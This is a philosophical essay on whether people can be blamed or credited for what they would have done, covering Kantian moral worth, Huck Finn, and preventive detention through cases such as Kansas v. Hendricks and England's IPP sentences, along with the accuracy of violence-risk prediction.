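Gary Watson discussed a related thought in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), using the case of Robert Harris, who suffered terrible abuse as a child and murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978. People who learn about Harris's childhood may suspect that they would have turned out as badly if they had gone through it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's paraphrase, Watson suggests that thinking "there but for the grace of God go I" may lead us to feel less blame.

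Crisp agrees that such thoughts sometimes soften our reactions, but he denies that they should entirely undermine those reactions. Two people can have equally bad characters and still differ morally in what they have actually decided to do. He also refuses to reduce the officer's punishment on these grounds, because he thinks other people's moral opportunities are irrelevant to how much punishment a wrongdoer should get.

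In *Situationism, Subjunctive Hypocrisy and Standing to Blame*, Adam Piovarchy argues that Milgram's obedient participants were blameworthy, but that most of us lack the standing to blame them because we would have done the same. Blaming them would be hypocritical even though we have never given anyone a shock. On this view, what the emigrant would have done matters morally without making him guilty. If he would have acted as the officer did, he loses the right to reproach him, while someone who would have refused keeps that right.

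One difficulty is that hardly anyone knows whether they would have obeyed. If 65 percent of people would obey, the other 35 percent are entitled to blame those who did, but many of the 65 percent will be confident that they would have refused. This is a good reason to be modest about condemning people, but it doesn't show that any particular person should keep quiet.

The restriction also seems too strong for victims. Suppose that one of the officer's prisoners would have become just as cruel a guard if she had been born into his family. It would be outrageous to tell her that she may not resent him. Part of what is wrong with hypocrisy is that hypocrites make an exception for themselves, and someone who would have done wrong doesn't have to do that. The emigrant could say that the officer did something terrible, and that he himself would have deserved the same blame if he had stayed and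 done the same. If he means it, I don't see why he has to be silent.

### How people judge what never happened

The psychologists Dale Miller, Penny Visser and Brian Staub (2005) studied what they called the "counterfactual sinner" in *How Surveillance Begets Perceptions of Dishonesty*. They found that surveillance can make observers think someone is less honest, even though she has done nothing wrong, because it leads them to imagine what she would have done if nobody had been watching. These are judgments of character, so they don't show that people hold her guilty of what they imagine. But the findings suggest that such judgments can be unreliable, since the decision to watch someone may have nothing to do with her character.

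Kneer and Machery asked about blame, but they compared only agents whose conduct had different results. Someone who blames Killer and Merely Reckless equally may still blame both more than Works Tonight, who never drove drunk.

People also use imagined misdeeds to judge themselves, usually in their own favor. Daniel Effron, Dale Miller and Benoît Monin (2012), in *Inventing Racist Roads Not Taken*, gave White participants a task and varied whether they could later point to something racist they might have done in it but didn't. Those who could felt they had given more evidence of their own virtue, and were afterward more likely to favor White people over Black people in decisions about jobs and money. In other experiments in the series, the researchers made participants insecure about being unprejudiced. These participants remembered an earlier task as having offered more chances to be racist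 than it had. They seem to have exaggerated those chances to get credit for not taking them.

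## Right actions done for the wrong reasons

Credit for acting rightly can depend on luck just as blame can, since people often do the right thing when it happens to suit them. The moral worth of a right action is the credit its agent deserves for it. If a man pulls a child out of a river only to collect a reward, he does the right thing, but hardly anyone would give him moral credit. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent deserves credit only if she would have acted rightly even against her own interest.

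### The merchant and the man of sympathy

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished acting in conformity with duty, which is doing what duty requires, from acting from duty, which is doing it because duty requires it. His first example is a merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. This honest pricing is also good business in a busy market. Kant supposes that the merchant cares only about his own advantage, and concludes that he is honest neither from duty nor from affection for his customers.

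A later example, the man of sympathy, is harder to accept. Some people are so sympathetic that they enjoy making others happy, with no thought of vanity or gain. Kant thinks their help deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. He then imagines that such a man loses all his sympathy through grief but still makes himself help others, only because it is his duty. Kant says the man's help now has moral worth for the first time.

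*Kant on Moral Worth* (Simmons 1989) starts from a joke by the poet Friedrich Schiller about this view. A man worries that he isn't virtuous because he enjoys helping his friends, and someone advises him to try to despise them so that he can do his duty with aversion.

Kant holds this view because, without the motive of duty, right action is only "contingent and precarious". Other motives will sometimes lead people to do what the moral law requires, but will more often lead them to break it. The merchant, for example, may start cheating once he has cornered the market, as Simmons points out. But that is a claim about circumstances the merchant isn't in, so it suggests a test that Kant's official criterion doesn't mention, namely whether the agent would still have acted rightly if doing so had been against their interest.

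### Luck in escaping temptation

Kant came closer to that test eight years later, in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). There he described people who have an easy conscience because they have never done anything very bad. They even think they deserve some credit for not being guilty of the offenses they see in others, and they never ask whether they owe this to luck. Perhaps they would have had the same vices if inability, temperament, upbringing or the time and place they lived in had not kept them out of temptation. Kant thought they were deceiving themselves. The emigrant would be one of them if he read about the trials of camp officers and felt pleased with his own record.

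Kant also quotes a member of the British Parliament who said that "every man has his price". Kant leaves readers to decide for themselves whether this is true. But he thinks that if everyone's virtue could give way to some temptation, and if people side with good or evil depending on which offers the larger and quicker reward, then nobody is righteous.

Kant condemns something in the person as he is now, although this sounds like the strictest kind of counterfactual test. In his view, everyone cares about both morality and their own happiness. A good person pursues happiness only as far as morality allows, while an evil person does what morality requires only as far as it suits him. The evil person may still behave perfectly, for example by always telling the truth because it spares him the anxiety of keeping his lies consistent. The fact that he would do wrong if tempted enough shows that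 he puts his happiness first, much as his conduct with the ring of Gyges would. Kant also insists that people freely choose which concern to put first, so he can hold them responsible for it without giving up the idea that responsibility requires control. However, he places this choice outside time, which makes it hard to understand how anyone could make it.

If we applied the strict test to actions, people would deserve very little credit. A woman who would lie under oath for ten million dollars, but not for less, would deserve none for telling the truth when doing so lost her a friend. If everyone would do wrong for a large enough sum, nobody would deserve credit for anything.

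Simmons avoids this by separating the worth of persons from the worth of actions. On his reading, Kant holds that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent does it from duty, and that a person has moral worth on an occasion if and only if she has adopted the right moral principle. A person can therefore have moral worth without doing a worthy action. She may have no duty to do at the time, be unable to do it, or fail through weakness and condemn herself for it. She may also be committed to helping others but feed her child out of love, in which case she has moral worth but the feeding doesn't. This distinction is of limited help with the remark about prices, because Simmons also holds that a worthy action requires a worthy agent at that moment. The truthful witness deserves credit only if she can be truly committed to honesty today even though she would lie for a higher price.

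### Battle citations and fitness reports

Richard Henson distinguished two things we might mean when we say that an action has moral worth. Banham (2011), in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*, explains both models:

- A **battle citation** honors a person for winning a significant fight against evil on that occasion. It requires that duty was the person's only motive.
- A **fitness report** certifies that the person was in good moral condition at the time. It requires that respect for duty was present and would have been enough by itself, whatever other motives were there too.

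Suppose a man visits his sick mother because he loves her and also because he thinks he ought to. On the battle model he earns no credit, because he had no reluctance to overcome, but on the fitness model he does, provided he would have gone out of duty alone.

Henson found the battle model in the *Groundwork*, where the man of sympathy earns moral worth only after his sympathy is gone. He found the fitness model in the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797). According to Banham, Henson used this distinction to answer Schiller's joke. The joke works only if Kant holds both that enjoying one's duty takes away the moral worth of doing it and that acting without moral worth is a defect. The *Groundwork* supports only the first claim. A soldier who has never been in battle has no medals, but that doesn't make him a worse soldier or give him a duty to look for a war. The *Doctrine of Virtue* supports only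 the second claim. Henson concluded that the two books are inconsistent with each other, because Kant hadn't thought enough about people who act from several motives at once.

The battle model doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, since the struggle really took place. But it makes credit depend heavily on luck, because people who never face a temptation can't earn credit by resisting it. The fitness model relies on only a modest counterfactual. The man must be someone who would have visited his mother even without the help of love, which doesn't imply that he would have visited her if he had hated her.

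### Why doing right must be no accident

Barbara Herman's 1981 reply to Henson depends on the difference between those two counterfactuals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a merchant's sense of duty pulls him toward honesty with a strength of 5, and his interest in profit pulls the same way with a strength of 3. If we take the profit away, duty is enough to keep him honest. But if the market changes so that profit pulls him toward cheating with a strength of 8, he cheats.

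Banham's *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011) explains why Herman thought this was a problem for the fitness model. To make the model work, Henson would have to require that the motive of duty be stronger than the agent's inclinations, whether they help or hinder. But this kind of strength is virtue, which belongs to a person's character, so moral worth would no longer be a feature of the particular action.

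Herman proposed instead that a dutiful action has moral worth when duty is the motive on which the agent actually acts. He may have other motives, as long as they don't determine what he does. Duty, unlike sympathy, gives him an interest in the *rightness* of his action, so it is no accident that he does the right thing. *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (Isserow 2019) gives a slightly altered version of Herman's example, in which someone sees an artist struggling to lift her painting outside a museum and hurries over to help. Herman thinks a person who simply wants to help would have been just as ready to help an art thief.

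Herman faults sympathy for what it would lead people to do in other cases, but this does not bring back the test she rejected, because a motive that favors the wrong action is different from one that is too weak to prevent it. When cheating is profitable, a stronger interest in profit makes a merchant more likely to cheat, while a stronger sense of duty makes him less likely to. If the merchant in the numerical example gives in, he cheats out of greed, not duty. So we can see what is wrong with the profit motive without asking how much temptation he could withstand.

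Herman's account has trouble with mixed motives, though. In *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Ferguson reports Noa Latham's objection that it makes no sense to say that a person has several motives for an action but is moved by only one of them. If either love or duty alone would have been enough for the man to visit his mother, it is hard to say what would make duty the motive he acted on. The counterfactuals don't help, because they are the same for both motives.

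### The rescuer and her dog

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits deny that duty has to be the motive. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) agrees with Kant about the merchant, whom she calls a prudent grocer. We are glad that he charges fair prices but feel that it is "a mere accident". On her view, he does not respond to the moral reasons for charging fairly, and people can respond to such reasons without thinking about duty.

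Nomy Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he regards Jim as property and feels guilty about not turning him in. He goes against what he thinks is his duty, so on Kant's view he can't deserve credit. But he acts out of compassion and some appreciation of Jim's value as a person, and that value seems to be what makes helping Jim right. Markovits argued in 2010 that someone is praiseworthy if and only if she does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

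Markovits also gives the most effective counterexample to counterfactual tests. A dog-lover risks her life to save a group of strangers, but she would have saved her dog instead if it had also been in danger. Withholding praise for that reason would be absurd. She might be a better person if she cared less about the dog, but she risked her life because the strangers needed help.

Anyone who agrees that the rescuer keeps her credit despite what she would have done has some reason to be cautious about blaming the emigrant. It would be odd if what he would have done were enough by itself to make him as guilty as the officer. The cases aren't exactly parallel, because the rescuer earned credit by what she did, and the emigrant did nothing comparably good or bad.

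Arpaly does give counterfactuals a smaller role. Isserow explains that, for Arpaly, anyone who acts for the right reasons deserves some credit, and those more strongly disposed to respond to such reasons deserve more. A woman who would help strangers even in hard times deserves more than one who helps only when life is going well. On this view, the dog-lover deserves praise, but perhaps less than a rescuer who would have saved the strangers in any case.

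Isserow thinks that even this goes too far, and explains why counterfactuals seem to matter in some cases and not in others. Suppose a woman dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. It may be true that she wouldn't have jumped in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane, but that doesn't detract from what she did. It would detract from it if she wouldn't have jumped in with no one watching, because that would suggest her actual motive was to win admiration. The counterfactual is only evidence of her motive, and we would think the same of her if we could read that motive directly.

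But this kind of evidence can mislead. A woman who jumps in to save the dog might be so timid that she could never do it without other people nearby. Then she wouldn't have jumped in alone, but it wouldn't follow that she wanted applause.

### Whether the agent has to know

Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King think that acting for the right reasons still leaves too much to chance. In Sliwa's example, as Isserow reports it, Jean gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to save her from great embarrassment. Sliwa asks what would have happened if the only way to prevent the embarrassment had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend. If Jean wanted only to spare her friend, it was a fluke that this led her to do something right.

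Replacing Jean's motive with a desire to do the right thing isn't enough. Thomas Hurka points out that a person with this desire might help Herman's art thief, mistakenly thinking that the duty to help outweighs any duty to respect property. Sliwa therefore requires both a concern to do what is right and *knowledge* that the action is right. If Jean knows that she ought to give her friend a lift, she couldn't easily have been wrong about it.

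Johnson King argues in *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020) that the agent has to do the right thing deliberately. If a diner orders soup because it is small and plain, without knowing that these features also make it the cheapest dish on the menu, she has ordered the cheapest dish only by accident. In the same way, someone can respond to the features that make an action right without doing it *because* it is right. This argument is persuasive about the word "accident", but it implies that Huck did the right thing only by accident, and many people would rather give him credit than accept the definition.

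Isserow objects that the knowledge requirement is too demanding. John sees a child drowning and isn't sure whether he must save her, because he thinks he may also have duties to himself. He has good reason to be slightly more confident that he must, so he swims out at some risk and brings her back. He doesn't know that this is the right thing to do, but it would be harsh to deny him credit. Isserow also thinks Sliwa concludes too much from Jean's case, since few people who want to spare a friend embarrassment would kill to do so.

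But Isserow doesn't think good intentions are enough either. Cara wants to do her duty but has no idea whether she ought to give to famine relief, so she flips a coin and gives because of how it lands. Isserow thinks Cara was merely lucky. Isserow proposes that a right action has moral worth only if the agent cares about its rightness, or about what makes it right, and does it competently, which requires justified beliefs about what she is doing. John meets this condition and Cara doesn't, but it is less clear that Huck does. Isserow says that people who respond to what makes an action right must be justified in believing they ought to do it, and Huck believes he ought not to.

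Tal and Tierney (2023) argue in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* that more than one kind of motivation can affect an action's moral worth, so there may be no need to choose a single motive. In any case, the dispute is mostly about what the agent has to understand or care about. Neither Sliwa nor Johnson King requires that Jean would still have driven her friend if doing so had meant losing a promotion.

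### What a friend would do

Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) is instead about what one person gives to another. Suppose a colleague helps you move house, but would have dropped you if something more amusing had come along. You have her help but not her friendship, even if nothing more amusing ever comes along. Pettit holds that friendship requires her to favor you in a range of situations, including some that never arise, such as when helping is inconvenient or you have become unpopular. Similarly, honesty requires telling you the truth even when a lie would be easier, and respect requires leaving you free to make your own choices even if other people come to dislike them.

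He illustrates this with Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*. Gwendolen loves Jack, who has told her that his name is Ernest. When Jack asks whether she would still love him under another name, she dismisses the question as a metaphysical speculation. Jack is right to worry about the answer, since it affects whether he has her love now.

One can object that the colleague isn't a friend simply because she doesn't care about you much, and that what she would do in other situations is only a sign of this, as in Isserow's example of the poodle. This seems right about friendship. Someone who cares about you is your friend even if she would turn against you after a brain injury. The objection works less well for respect. In his earlier work on political freedom, Pettit discussed a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Even if the master is fond of him and very unlikely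 to change, the slave is not free, because he can do as he likes only as long as his master lets him.

A harder problem is deciding which situations to count. If we count every possible situation, nobody has ever had a friend. In a version of Milgram's experiment where the learner was a friend or relative, 3 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. If real friendship has to survive an experimenter's orders, those three were not real friends, and neither is anyone else who would have done the same, even after forty years of loyalty. But if we count only situations that are likely to arise, a kindly master's slave counts as free. So we have to consider a wider range of situations for masters than for friends.

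Pettit can answer that each good has its own range. Friendship, for example, doesn't require anyone to help with a bank robbery. For political freedom, he proposed an "eyeball test", under which people need enough protection to look one another in the eye without fear or deference, except where their society would regard that fear or deference as mere timidity. The test gives sensible results, but it makes the range depend partly on local expectations, so the same protection might be enough for freedom in one country and not in another.

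Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that Pettit's view of freedom requires something no society can provide. However good the laws are, enough people could always unite to overpower anyone they chose. Ignoring such a remote possibility seems reasonable, but Pettit can't easily do so, because the possibility that a kindly master will turn cruel is also remote.

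Pettit's view is compatible with Markovits's. The strangers owe the dog-lover their lives, and she deserves praise for saving them, but they would be unwise to count on her next time.

### Two shopkeepers, thirty years

Velleman presents Kant's contrast as one between two shopkeepers who both give correct change. The first, whom we can call Otto, does it to attract customers. The second, Greta, would prefer to shortchange people and refrains only because it is wrong. Suppose each serves 100 customers a day, 300 days a year, for 30 years, and gives correct change in all 900,000 transactions. Suppose also that Greta would start cheating if the bank were about to take her shop, but that never happens.

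| View | Otto | Greta |
|---|---|---|
| Henson's battle citation | No credit | Credit whenever she overcomes a wish to cheat |
| Henson's fitness report | No credit | Credit, because duty is enough by itself |
| Duty must outweigh any temptation | No credit | No credit, because she would cheat to save the shop |
| Herman | No credit | Credit, because she acts from duty |
| Arpaly and Markovits | No credit | Credit only if she cares that the money belongs to the customer |
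| Sliwa and Johnson King | No credit | Credit, if she knows that cheating is wrong |
| Isserow | No credit | Credit, if she has good reason to think that cheating is wrong |
| Pettit | His customers get correct change but not honesty | Her customers get honesty, if the threat from the bank is outside the range |

On Arpaly's and Markovits's views, Greta gets no credit if all she thinks is "this is wrong", because she isn't responding to what *makes* it wrong. Most people who say they won't cheat because it is wrong are probably also thinking of the customer, so few real shopkeepers may lose credit on these views.

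We can't tell from their accounts which of the two is Greta, because both motives predict the same 900,000 results. One unusual day might reveal it, for example if a tourist who will never come back pays with a fifty, thinking it is a twenty. Otto himself may not know which motive he has. Kant observed that a liar can turn to honesty for the sake of his reputation, practice it for years and come to regard himself as virtuous. He thought this changes the man's habits but not his heart, which only God can see directly.

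Nobody in the table gives Otto any credit, because he is honest only to protect himself. He would get none even if his honesty were reliable. Suppose he is wrongly convinced that every cheat gets caught in the end. He would then give the tourist correct change even if he had the only shop in town or were about to lose it. His honesty would be more reliable than Greta's, and a parent who had to send a small child out with a large banknote in the week the bank called in her loan should send the child to Otto.

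## Punishing acts and detaining the dangerous

A parent who trusts Otto with a banknote, but gives him no moral credit, has judged both what he deserves and what he will probably do. States also make both kinds of judgment. Criminal courts punish people for what they have done and, at least in theory, in proportion to what they deserve. Other laws let the state lock people up because of what they are likely to do.

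### Why a crime needs an act

Lamond, in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, describes the legal theorist Andrew Simester's account of criminal guilt, which has four elements. There has to be a wrong, meaning a breach of a moral duty, and it has to be the defendant's own. The defendant needs enough rational control over his actions, which rules out small children and some people with severe mental illness. He also has to be to blame for the wrong, because he cared too little about other people's interests when he acted. The emigrant may well care too little about other people, but he doesn't meet the first condition because he has done nothing that a prosecutor could charge him with.

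In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), long the standard account of English law, William Blackstone argued that earthly courts cannot punish a mere intention because they cannot "search the heart" except through what people outwardly do. This reason would not apply to God, who could see that Thomson's second judge was corrupt even if nobody offered him a bribe.

Even if courts could read minds, there would be other reasons to punish only acts. Someone who intends to commit a crime can still change his mind, and he has less reason to if he is already guilty. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart also valued the control that a law about acts gives people over their lives, since they can avoid prison by choosing not to do what it forbids. Nobody could choose to obey a law against being the sort of person who would have served in a camp.

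Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt only if they do an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the crime. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher had found a man in the boys' lavatories of a school, where he had no right to be. He ran off, leaving a rucksack that contained a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. The Court of Appeal had little doubt about what he intended, but most parents would consider the man it freed very dangerous. It quashed the conviction because he had never approached a pupil, and so had not yet done enough to be guilty of the attempt.

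The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template, draws the line earlier. It requires a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the person's criminal purpose, and lying in wait for a victim can be enough. Under that rule, Georg was probably guilty of attempted murder before the truck got in his way. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 covers even earlier conduct, including anything done to prepare for an act of terrorism, provided the person intends to commit one or to help someone else do so. But even this law requires an intention and some conduct, and the emigrant had neither.

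Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of luck and punishment, asked why a criminal whose plan fails by accident should get a lighter punishment when he "may be equally dangerous and equally wicked". An assassin whose bullet hits a bird is both dangerous and wicked, but the two don't always go together. A man who poisons his only rich aunt for her money deserves a very long sentence, although he may be no danger to anyone afterward. If a brain tumor makes a man attack strangers, he is very dangerous but may deserve no punishment.

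### Robinson's needle marks

In 1960, a Los Angeles police officer examined Lawrence Robinson's arms and found scars and needle marks. California law made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", punishable by at least 90 days in jail. The judge told the jurors that they could convict Robinson for being an addict even if they did not agree that he had used drugs in the city.

In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that punishing someone for being addicted to narcotics was cruel and unusual. Justice Potter Stewart compared the law to one that made it a crime to be mentally ill or to have leprosy, and wrote that even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold. He also noted that the state could prosecute addicts at any time until they reformed. Moore objects to punishing people for bad character on much the same grounds.

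Later courts have read *Robinson* narrowly. In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld an alcoholic's conviction for public drunkenness because Texas had punished him for being drunk in public on a particular occasion, not for being an alcoholic. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the Court let an Oregon city fine and eventually jail people for camping on public land, reasoning that camping is something a person does. The dissenting justices answered that for people with nowhere else to go, a ban on sleeping outside amounts to a ban on being homeless. Both sides accepted that *Robinson* bars punishing people for a mere status, but they disagreed about whether it also protects people who have no lawful place to sleep.

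Although *Robinson* barred states from punishing people for being addicted, Stewart wrote that a state could force addicts into treatment and confine them for that purpose.

### Leroy Hendricks at the end of his sentence

Leroy Hendricks had been sexually abusing children, on and off, since 1955. In 1994, as he neared release after nearly ten years in prison for his latest offenses, Kansas used a new law to keep him confined as a "sexually violent predator". The law applied to people whose mental abnormality or personality disorder made them likely to commit further sexual violence. Hendricks testified that he could not control the urge when he got "stressed out", and that only his death would be sure to stop him.

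In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the confinement was civil and not retributive, so it did not punish Hendricks a second time for crimes he had already served his sentence for. In Thomas's view, the convictions served only as evidence of Hendricks's condition. The dissenting justices pointed out that Kansas had waited to commit him until he was about to leave prison and had then given him hardly any treatment, which made the confinement look much like a longer prison sentence.

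The Court had also required a condition, besides danger, that made it difficult or impossible for the person to control himself. It clarified this requirement in *Kansas v. Crane* (2002). Michael Crane had exposed himself to a woman at a tanning salon and, about half an hour later, threatened to rape a clerk in a video shop before running away. The Court held that Kansas did not have to prove that he had no control at all, but it did have to prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior". Otherwise, the justices reasoned, nothing would separate him from an ordinary repeat offender, whom the state has to release when his sentence ends.

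Stephen Morse, a law professor and trained psychologist, thinks these cases expose a gap in the law. In *Neither Desert nor Disease* (1999), he explains that the state may normally lock up responsible people as punishment for what they have done, and people who are dangerous because of a disorder that makes them not responsible. Neither ground covers someone who is dangerous but responsible, and who has not yet committed a crime or has already served his sentence. According to Morse, Kansas filled the gap by stretching the idea of disease. If Hendricks could not control himself, it is hard to see why he deserved ten years in prison, and if he could, he was a responsible adult who had served his time.

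One can reply that self-control comes in degrees, and that Hendricks may have had enough to deserve punishment but too little for anyone to rely on. That description is plausible, but it would also fit many burglars and drunk drivers, and nobody proposes to commit them when their sentences end.

### A nine-month tariff and twenty years in prison

From 2005, courts in England and Wales could sentence dangerous offenders to imprisonment for public protection (IPP) without finding that they had a disease. Lord Thomas, who later became the country's most senior judge, explains in *Indefinite jail terms are indefensible* how IPP worked and calls it preventive detention. Judges had to impose it for a wide range of crimes, including fairly minor ones, if the offender met a legal test of "dangerousness". The judge set a "tariff" of half the prison term the crime would otherwise have carried. After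 serving it, the prisoner could apply for release, but the Parole Board would grant release only if it no longer considered detention necessary to protect the public.

The tariff lets us estimate how much of a sentence was for the crime and how much was for the prediction. Thomas mentions one person with a tariff of nine months who has served 20 years. The ordinary sentence would have been about 18 months, so more than 18 of those years are based on a prediction of what this person might do.

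Ashley Pymont was 18 when he threatened someone with a knife at a bus stop over a demand for 30 pence. According to Nation.Cymru's *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences*, he was still in prison about 20 years later, in August 2026, when the Court of Appeal replaced his indefinite sentence (IPP) with a three-year one. The court has overturned other IPPs, and in several cases described in The Justice Gap's *Appeal judges overturn six indeterminate sentences*, the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice doubted that the sentencing judges had given enough weight to the offenders' youth. A judge may be right that an 18-year-old is dangerous, but dispositions change, and an indefinite sentence can last much longer than the disposition that justified it.

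Parliament abolished IPP in 2012, but only for new cases. Thomas says over 6,000 people received the sentence, while the criminal justice writer Russell Webster puts the figure at 8,711. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026), the number who had never been released fell from 6,078 in June 2012 to 856 in June 2026 and 832 at the end of September. A further 1,415 people had been released and then recalled, according to the ministry's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). Of the 856, all but five were known to have passed their tariff, and about eight in ten of those had passed it by at least ten years.

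Officials can recall someone to prison without a new conviction. In *Prisoners* (Richards, 2026), a government minister explained that they do so when they judge that his risk has risen too far to manage outside prison, and when his behavior resembles how he behaved around the time of the original offense. Officials can therefore use a prediction to return someone to prison as well as to keep him there.

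The first changes helped people already released. Under the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024, the Parole Board can consider ending supervision three years after a person's first release, instead of ten. Mahmood (2024), in *Thursday 5th September 2024*, told Parliament as justice secretary that this would help rehabilitated offenders move on safely. For those still in prison, a working group convened by the Howard League, a penal reform charity, proposed that the Parole Board should have to set each prisoner a release date within two years. Ministers refused. Westminster Brief's *IPP Sentences* (2025), a transcript of a House of Lords debate, records the government insisting that the Board must first find a prisoner safe to release. The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail* reported the ministry's projection that under this policy at least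 520 people would still be awaiting their first release in March 2030.

The government has since changed its position. On August 30, 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end the sentence during the current Parliament. Law Gazette reports that the justice secretary, Alex Norris, repeated the promise to MPs two days later. The Justice Gap's *‘Twenty years of damage’* points out that neither had explained what would happen to individual prisoners.

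The two sides in this dispute mostly answer different questions, one about what prisoners deserve and the other about how dangerous they are. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) calls it deeply unjust that people remain in prison after serving their sentences "many times over". The Conservative politician Nick Timothy replies, in London Loves Business' *Fears as hundreds of sex offenders to be 'let loose on the streets'*, that they are still in prison because the Parole Board thinks it unsafe to release them. Both could be right, since a man may have served far more punishment than he deserved and still be likely to hurt someone.

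Timothy's argument does not easily explain why only these prisoners should have to pass the test. The Independent's *Imprisoned indefinitely for stealing a phone?* observes that the state takes the same kind of risk with every prisoner who finishes a sentence. If two equally dangerous men committed the same robbery, one in March 2005 and the other a year later, the first was released on a fixed date and the second may still be in prison. This difference is a matter of luck, but it affects how the state treats the two men, not how much either is to blame.

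Courts still take danger into account, but with limits. Since 2012 they have been able to give dangerous offenders an extended sentence, which has a fixed end and adds a longer period of supervision after prison. The Ministry of Justice reports that 9,697 prisoners were serving one on June 30, 2026.

### How often predictions of violence are right

In a 2012 *BMJ* paper, Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled data on nine widely used risk assessment tools, covering 24,827 people in 73 samples from 13 countries. Among people rated moderate or high risk by the tools for predicting violence, 41 percent went on to be violent, while 91 percent of those rated low risk did not. So these tools were much better at identifying people who were safe to release than people who would be violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that courts should not rely on such tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing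 or release.

Newer reviews have found broadly similar results. In 2022, Fazel and other colleagues reviewed 36 studies of 11 tools that courts use in sentencing. Accuracy is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the larger independent studies, the results ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Smaller studies, and those with a tool's developers among the authors, tended to report better results. A 2023 review by Ogonah and colleagues of tools for patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals also found mostly moderate accuracy.

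Even a fairly good test makes many mistakes when most people would not reoffend. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 prisoners would commit another violent crime if released. A test with 80 percent sensitivity flags 80 percent of those who would reoffend, and if it also has 80 percent specificity, it clears 80 percent of those who wouldn't.

1. Of the 100 who would reoffend, the test flags 80 and misses 20.
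2. Of the 900 who would not, it clears 720 and flags 180.
3. So it flags 260 people, of whom 80, or 31 percent, would reoffend.

The same test gives very different results in other groups:

| Would reoffend, out of 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

So calling a test "80 percent accurate" means little unless we also know how common the crime is. Real tools can also do worse than the one in the example. In the 2012 review, the tools for violence had a sensitivity of 92 percent but a specificity of only 36 percent. If 100 out of 1,000 people would reoffend, a tool like that would flag 668 people, and only 92 of them, about 14 percent, would reoffend.

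If the state detains all 260 people whom the test flagged, none of them can hurt anyone outside. The 180 who would have lived peacefully then look exactly like the 80 who would not. Detention masks any violent disposition, and a man with no such disposition has no way to prove it. If he behaves well inside, officials can put that down to the guards and the locked doors. If he gets into a fight, they have new evidence against him. (Peaceful conduct in prison is surely *some* evidence in his favor, but prison is a very different place from the one where the test predicts he will be violent.)

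Releasing a man who goes on to hurt someone, on the other hand, produces a victim and often a newspaper story. A parole board that wants to avoid visible mistakes will therefore detain too many people, and hardly anyone will be able to show that it did. The usual test for release makes this worse, because the board can refuse without finding that the prisoner would probably hurt someone. In 2024, the Board turned down Nicholas Bidar, who had been in prison since 2009 for robberies and for using a gun to resist arrest, because it was "not satisfied" that releasing him would be safe.

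We occasionally learn how people detained as dangerous would behave elsewhere because a court forces the state to move them. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. In 1966, the Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to the same hearing as other civil patients, and the state moved 967 people in his position to ordinary hospitals. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for about four years. Only about 20 percent were violent toward anyone in that time, although the state had held all of them as dangerous. The patients were middle-aged on average, and many stayed in a hospital, so we can't infer from this figure how they would have behaved at 25 or on the street.

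It may also be wrong to think of the 180 as particular people. As with Milgram's participants, each of the 260 might simply have had a 31 percent chance of reoffending. The test would then have made no mistake about anyone, since it correctly picked out people with a raised chance of violence. Yet each would lose his liberty over a crime he probably would not have committed. Even a perfect test that flagged only the 80 would not settle what anyone deserves. The state would know whom to stop, but they would still not be guilty of crimes they hadn't yet committed.

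### What makes someone liable to detention

Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, objects less to detaining dangerous people than to calling it punishment. In *Punishing Dangerousness* (2001), he argues that American legislatures have hidden preventive detention inside criminal sentences, above all through laws that give repeat offenders very long terms. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2003, Gary Ewing had stolen three golf clubs worth about $400 each and, because of his earlier convictions, received 25 years to life under California's "three strikes" law. Hardly anyone would say that he deserved 25 years for the golf clubs, but the Court upheld the sentence, partly because California was entitled to incapacitate repeat offenders.

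Robinson thinks that disguising preventive detention as punishment makes it harder to do either well. It gives people punishments they don't deserve, and it prevents crime inefficiently. A long criminal record takes years to build up, so the longest terms often go to people nearing the age at which most offenders stop. He would have courts set sentences according to desert and have a separate system openly detain anyone still dangerous afterward, with regular reviews and non-punitive conditions. IPP matched this proposal only in part. It separated the tariff from the detention that followed, but people served both in the same prisons.

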